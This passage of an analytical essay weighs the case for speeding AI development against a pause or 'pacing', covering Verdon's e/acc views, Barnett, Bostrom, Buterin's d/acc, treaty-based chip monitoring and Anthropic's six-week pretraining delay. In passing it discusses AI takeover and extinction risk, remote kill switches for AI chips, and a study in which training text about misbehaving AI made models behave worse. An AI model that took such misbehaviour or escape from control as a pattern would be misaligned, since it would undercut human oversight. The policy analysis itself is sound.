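Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers can easily miss this. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, summarized the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though the next line mentioned slowing down near the end.

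Critics mostly attack the decision to count only existing people. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying on its own.

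The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because a patient can refuse an operation, but people can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence if someone else launches it.

### Barnett's case against delay

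Barnett rejects the argument of *Astronomical Waste* for a different reason. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and could settle the galaxy. The loss would then be the lives of the eight billion people now alive. He agrees that this would be terrible, but he thinks it is comparable in scale to the deaths that delay causes.

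His reply works only if the machines' lives would be worth living. Barnett sees no good reason to think that only biological minds can matter. But we know that people can enjoy their lives, and we know very little about what such machines would feel or want, so it would be rash to treat the swap as even.

He is more moderate than Andreessen on the trade-off. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He rejects the longer delay because, he says, nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in those ten years. That figure is too high, since at today's rate about 620 million people die in a decade from all causes.

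The calculation above supports Barnett if AI would prevent every death, because a ten-year delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.75 points, and the delay he rejects would be just worth it. His confidence comes mostly from his beliefs that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Someone who shares his values but not those beliefs could reasonably favour a slowdown.

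### Who would receive the cures

The technology critic Molly White and the AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo, who wrote in the journal Science in October 2025, have both questioned who would benefit. White has also argued that promises to cure every disease distract from the harm AI is already doing to workers and artists.

Andreessen answers that technology spreads its benefits widely. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. But the other 98 per cent goes largely to people who can get the product. Tuberculosis, for example, has been curable since the mid-twentieth century but still kills more than a million people a year.

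Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence soonest, because they have the least to lose and the least time to wait. This is true only if the treatments reach them, and he sets aside the question of which countries and people would gain most. Unequal access is a reason to use a lower f in the sum, which means that a smaller gain in safety would justify a delay. It isn't a reason to hold back a cure, since a drug that reaches poor countries fifteen years late still reaches them earlier if someone invents it earlier.

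### Human lives or cosmic growth

All these calculations count people, but Verdon measures value by the capture of energy, which gives human lives no special weight. Each year 62 million people die and roughly 130 million are born, so the deaths need not lower civilisation's energy use. By his measure, treating a retired cancer patient might do less good than building a power station.

Verdon is also lukewarm about immortality, the greatest benefit on offer. He told Hsu that he is "for longevity" and would upload his mind to a computer, but that he doesn't need to live forever. He said that if immortality were best for evolution, people would already be immortal. That is a poor argument, because evolution also left people with cancer and bad eyesight. But if he is right that a changing world is better off without immortal people, postponing a cure for ageing is not obviously a loss.

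Andreessen is more consistent here. He calls people "the ultimate resource" and wants at least 50 billion of them. By his own standard, extinction would be the worst possible result, so he can't dismiss the risk without some idea of how large it is.

Verdon can't consistently argue both that slowing AI costs lives and that the growth of intelligence over billions of years is what counts. If that growth is what counts, a ten-year delay hardly matters, and neither do the people who die during it. If those people are what counts, an AI that killed them all could not make up for it by capturing the Sun's entire output.

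## The case against a pause, and the critics' answers

A pause is a halt to developing more capable AI models, by one country or by agreement among several. Andreessen objects that a pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Verdon thinks a pause would also be dangerous in itself, because it would make society less adaptable and put a few people in charge of AI. He adds that governments would cheat on it, and that the fear behind it helps cause the disaster people are afraid of.

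### Variance and Fisher's theorem

Verdon told Hsu that the doomers want to "kill variance" so that they can feel in control. He pictures a free market as many walkers spread across a landscape, any of whom may find a path the others missed. A central planner, however clever, sees only a small part of the landscape. He pointed to the work of Ronald Fisher for a more formal version of this argument.

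Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. It states that the rate at which selection raises a population's mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast a type of organism multiplies, and "additive" picks out the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes simply adding up. For organisms that copy themselves exactly, the proof is short:

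dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

dr̄/dt = Σ rᵢ dpᵢ/dt = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² = Var(r)

Here pᵢ is type i's share of the population, rᵢ is its growth rate, and r̄ is the average growth rate. Suppose half the population grows by 1 per cent a year and half by 3 per cent. The average is 2 per cent, and selection raises it by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the halves grow by 0 and 4 per cent instead, the average still starts at 2 per cent but rises four times as fast.

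E/acc applies this to companies, arguing that good methods spread as successful firms grow and others copy them, so a rule that makes every firm work in the same way slows improvement. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem describes only the effect of selection in a fixed environment, and a worsening environment can cancel the gain. Selection also works by eliminating failures. When a firm goes bankrupt, its competitors carry on, but there is only one human civilisation, so nobody would be left to carry on if an experiment killed everyone.

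More variance also means more disasters. Suppose the results of an experiment follow a bell curve, and a catastrophe is any result at least four standard deviations below the average. The chance of a catastrophe is about 3 in 100,000. If the spread doubles but the average and the threshold for catastrophe stay the same, the chance rises to about 2.3 per cent, about 700 times as high.

Hsu suggested to Verdon that doomers would accept as much variance as they could get if the risk of a terrible outcome stayed low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters and a society that is too rigid eventually cracks. This is sometimes true, and a ban on the largest models would block some good ones. But societies often restrict one kind of danger without giving up experimentation. Virologists can study thousands of viruses without permission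 to release any. A pause on the largest training runs would leave Extropic free to develop its chips, and might even increase investment in it.

Verdon also compared acceleration to the stock market, where cautious people keep their money safe but only those who take calculated risks compound their wealth. But compounding makes ruin worse. An investor who each year has a 99 per cent chance of a 50 per cent gain and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything gets a very high average return, but has a 37 per cent chance of having any money left after a hundred years.

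### Who would control the computers

Verdon thinks a pause carries its own risk of ruin. Hsu explained the reasoning for him, saying that a pause would fail if even Singapore kept building, so it would need a world government, and whoever ran that government could control everyone else. Verdon said that it would have to police "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement, and ban whole branches of knowledge. He expects such an authority to attract people who want power, even if its founders mean well. He told Fridman that engineers protect a quantum computer by spreading information across many parts, so that one fault can't destroy it. He gave OpenAI as an example of concentrated control, because a few board members nearly brought the company down in November 2023.

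People have good historical reasons to fear unchecked power, but rapid AI development can concentrate power too. Fridman told Verdon that slowing down and speeding up can each centralise power or spread it. A pause that applied only to the largest developers would give smaller ones time to catch up.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained how speed could help a leader in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. For example, if each developer's growth rate is proportional to its current size and one starts 10 per cent ahead, the leader will be 11 times as large as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold.

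Verdon doubts that AI will grow like this. He told Fridman that he expects "one big exponential", so his belief that rapid development won't upset the balance of power depends partly on that forecast. By 2026, although there had been no pause, he was complaining to Hsu that Anthropic had pulled ahead with its Mythos model, and that there would be less trouble if OpenAI and xAI had models as good.

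Pause advocates also propose an international agreement that would be narrower than a world government. Greenberg (2026), in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, interviewed Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a treaty against superintelligence. In November 2025 the institute's researchers published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The monitoring would cover groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together would cost roughly half a million dollars. The 100,000 dollars' worth of processors in Verdon's basement would probably have fallen below that threshold.

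The draft would prohibit some research as well as large training runs, so he is right that a serious pause means banning some knowledge. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller groups of them.

But Verdon's own theory of government leaves room for a simple limit, such as a single number capping the computation in a training run. He told Hsu that the top of a hierarchy receives little information, so it should issue only a few simple commands. His model was the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies.

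### Whether governments would cheat

Verdon told Hsu that if China and the United States agreed to pause, "secretly they wouldn't pause" because they had too much to gain. He also detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. He said nuclear weapons are useful only for destruction, whereas intelligence creates order, and that the remedy for a harmful AI is a better AI.

He is right that AI's usefulness makes cheating more tempting. But nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, including fission power, which e/acc supporters want more of, and inspectors check that countries with reactors aren't making bombs. The history of arms control suggests that verification matters a great deal. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The Soviet Union and the United States destroyed nearly 2,700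 missiles under a 1987 treaty that did provide for inspections.

AI chips are easier to monitor than germs because their production depends on a few companies. Verdon himself told Fridman that he worried about this concentration. Besides Nvidia's dominance, he pointed to TSMC in Taiwan, which does most of the advanced manufacturing with machines from the Dutch company ASML. He feared that anyone who captured one of these companies could control the industry, but having so few of them would also make it easier for inspectors to count chips. Some cheating would probably still happen, but a programme that had to hide its data centres would likely move more slowly than one in an open race.

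Many advocates of a pause agree with Verdon that America can't solve the problem alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The group would have America pause its research at once to show that it was serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

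The pause advocate Liron Shapira takes encouragement from the US government's 2026 ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. He thought the reason for the ban was foolish, but that the ban proved a government can stop AI. It showed only that a government can stop one company from offering a model, which is much easier than stopping two rival powers from training new ones in secret.

### The evidence for hyperstition

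Verdon believes that dwelling on doom makes it more likely. He gave Hsu the example of researchers who fear a terrible virus, study how one might work, and then let it escape from the laboratory. He also cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that brains act to make their predictions come true. Verdon says former doomers write to tell him they gave up despair and started companies.

Expectations sometimes fulfil themselves. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Some experimental evidence suggests that this can happen with AI too. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models on different amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per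 cent.

That point supports Verdon, but developers can act on it by changing what they train models on, without anyone having to stop worrying. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments restricted those chemicals from 1987, and the layer is recovering. Friston's theory gives no way to determine which of these cases AI resembles. Verdon's letters show that optimism can change a person's career, but not that it can change whether an AI system is safe.

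The idea also counts against Verdon's claim about cheating. If Washington and Beijing each believe the other will secretly break a deal, neither will sign one, so by his own reasoning he should be careful about predicting cheating.

### What e/acc would do instead

Verdon accepts some checks on AI. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He argued that customers would then refuse to buy unreliable systems, and that independent auditors would appear because buyers would want proof of reliability. He compared this to breeding dogs from wolves, since people keep running the models that serve them well. When Fridman read him a proposal from several leading AI scientists that companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary.

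Fridman objected that buyers lack good information and that some sellers cheat. AI can also harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers. For example, a model that satisfies one customer may help someone else make a weapon. Liability is meant to make the company pay for such harm, but a company can't pay more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that liability must stay but isn't enough without regulation.

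Verdon's other safeguard is to spread AI widely. He supports open-source models, which anyone can download and change, so that leading companies never get far ahead of everyone else. He told Hsu that America needs a "Second Amendment for AI compute", by analogy with the constitutional right to bear arms, and that people should own AI systems that run on their own machines.

Releasing AI models for anyone to copy would make it harder for a government or company to control everyone through AI. It would also make mistakes permanent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Verdon trusts good AI to defend against bad AI. That may work in computing, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even after a computer has designed it.

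In 2026 Verdon conceded to Hsu that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but said that no current proposal had the right scope and that it was best to have no regulation until people understood how the technology works. A supporter of a pause could cite the same lack of understanding as a reason to wait before building anything more powerful.

### The debate with Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in 2024. The moderator mostly let them talk, and they spent more time on Verdon's views than on Leahy's.

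Leahy began with openness, asking whether weapon designs should be available to everyone. The question is hard for e/acc because any angry person with enough skill could then build the weapon. But if some designs should be kept secret, openness has exceptions, and the two sides have to discuss whether advanced AI should be one. A listener who felt somewhat closer to e/acc wrote in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* that the first hour was "insufferable" because Verdon kept avoiding direct questions. Verdon eventually granted that some technologies should possibly be banned.

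Leahy also argued that society has to set bounds on competition, and that the state's power to use force ultimately upholds them. Verdon later accused him online of calling for violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes on the debate, thought the accusation was nonsense, since Leahy was describing how any system of law works, but he thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake by bringing up force.

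Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Verdon kept changing position. He would happily work with Verdon in his milder moments, when Verdon shared much of Leahy's picture of the world, asked Leahy some excellent questions that lack good answers, and admitted that he valued things other than growth and free energy. But Mowshowitz found that at other times Verdon made sweeping claims, then retreated to something reasonable when Leahy challenged them, and that on Twitter he insulted people.

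The charge is fair. Verdon shifted in the same way in his 2026 interview with Hsu, where he called progress unstoppable but also warned that doomers might stifle it. He has explained the Twitter character as a strategy, but that doesn't excuse the shifts in a long conversation under his own name. They matter because he needs the bold position to condemn every pause. The mild one, which allows some bans and perhaps some later regulation, doesn't rule out a limited pause.

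### Buterin and d/acc

In a 2023 essay, Buterin introduced an alternative he calls d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He said he was very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology, and pointed out that fears of overpopulation had helped inspire forced sterilisation in India and China's one-child policy. But he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, beginning with those that protect people without giving anyone a new weapon. His examples include cleaner indoor air, nasal vaccines that stop infections from spreading, and better defences against cyberattacks, misinformation and invading armies.

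Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026 on a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summed up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. Both men want open models and widely spread computing power, but they disagree over whether anyone can or should steer technological progress.

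According to a summary from Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin said in a segment on whether to slow AI that he doesn't oppose AGI but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He would accept a four-year delay but not a four-hundred-year one. He also said that more computing power can't speed up progress that depends on attention to people's individual circumstances, and gave the example of homeless people living in the same city as engineers who build advanced technology.

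This answers the charge that anyone who wants to slow AI opposes progress. Four years could be long enough to install air filters and repair software, and the benefits of AGI would still come within most people's lifetimes. But d/acc depends on telling defence from attack, and the same AI can often do both. Buterin himself doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

He suggested one way to make it possible in a January 2025 essay. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would work for all the chips or none, so someone who captured one of the bodies could switch off the world's AI but couldn't keep it for themselves. This partly addresses Verdon's fear of a central authority.

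### Anthropic's six-week delay

By late 2026, many people who wanted AI development to slow were asking for "pacing" rather than a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

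On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In his explanation, reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had echoed his call for guardrails. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, a position close to Verdon's.

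Verdon's earlier remarks suggest how e/acc might interpret the delay. A few months before it, he speculated to Hsu that Anthropic might care less about making a great product than about controlling AI. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) raised the milder suspicion that pacing may be sincere but would also give the leading companies time to deal with problems their rapid progress had created. But not every accelerationist objects to pacing. Rao (2026) defended it in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

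Companies would also need to agree on what to limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss does not measure gains from the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

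Anthropic's delay has a similar gap, because its other research continues. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's other experiment is a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expected this to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up as AI took over its own development. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would cause a delay of about two months. By the break-even calculation for lives, a three-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points, even if AI would prevent every death.
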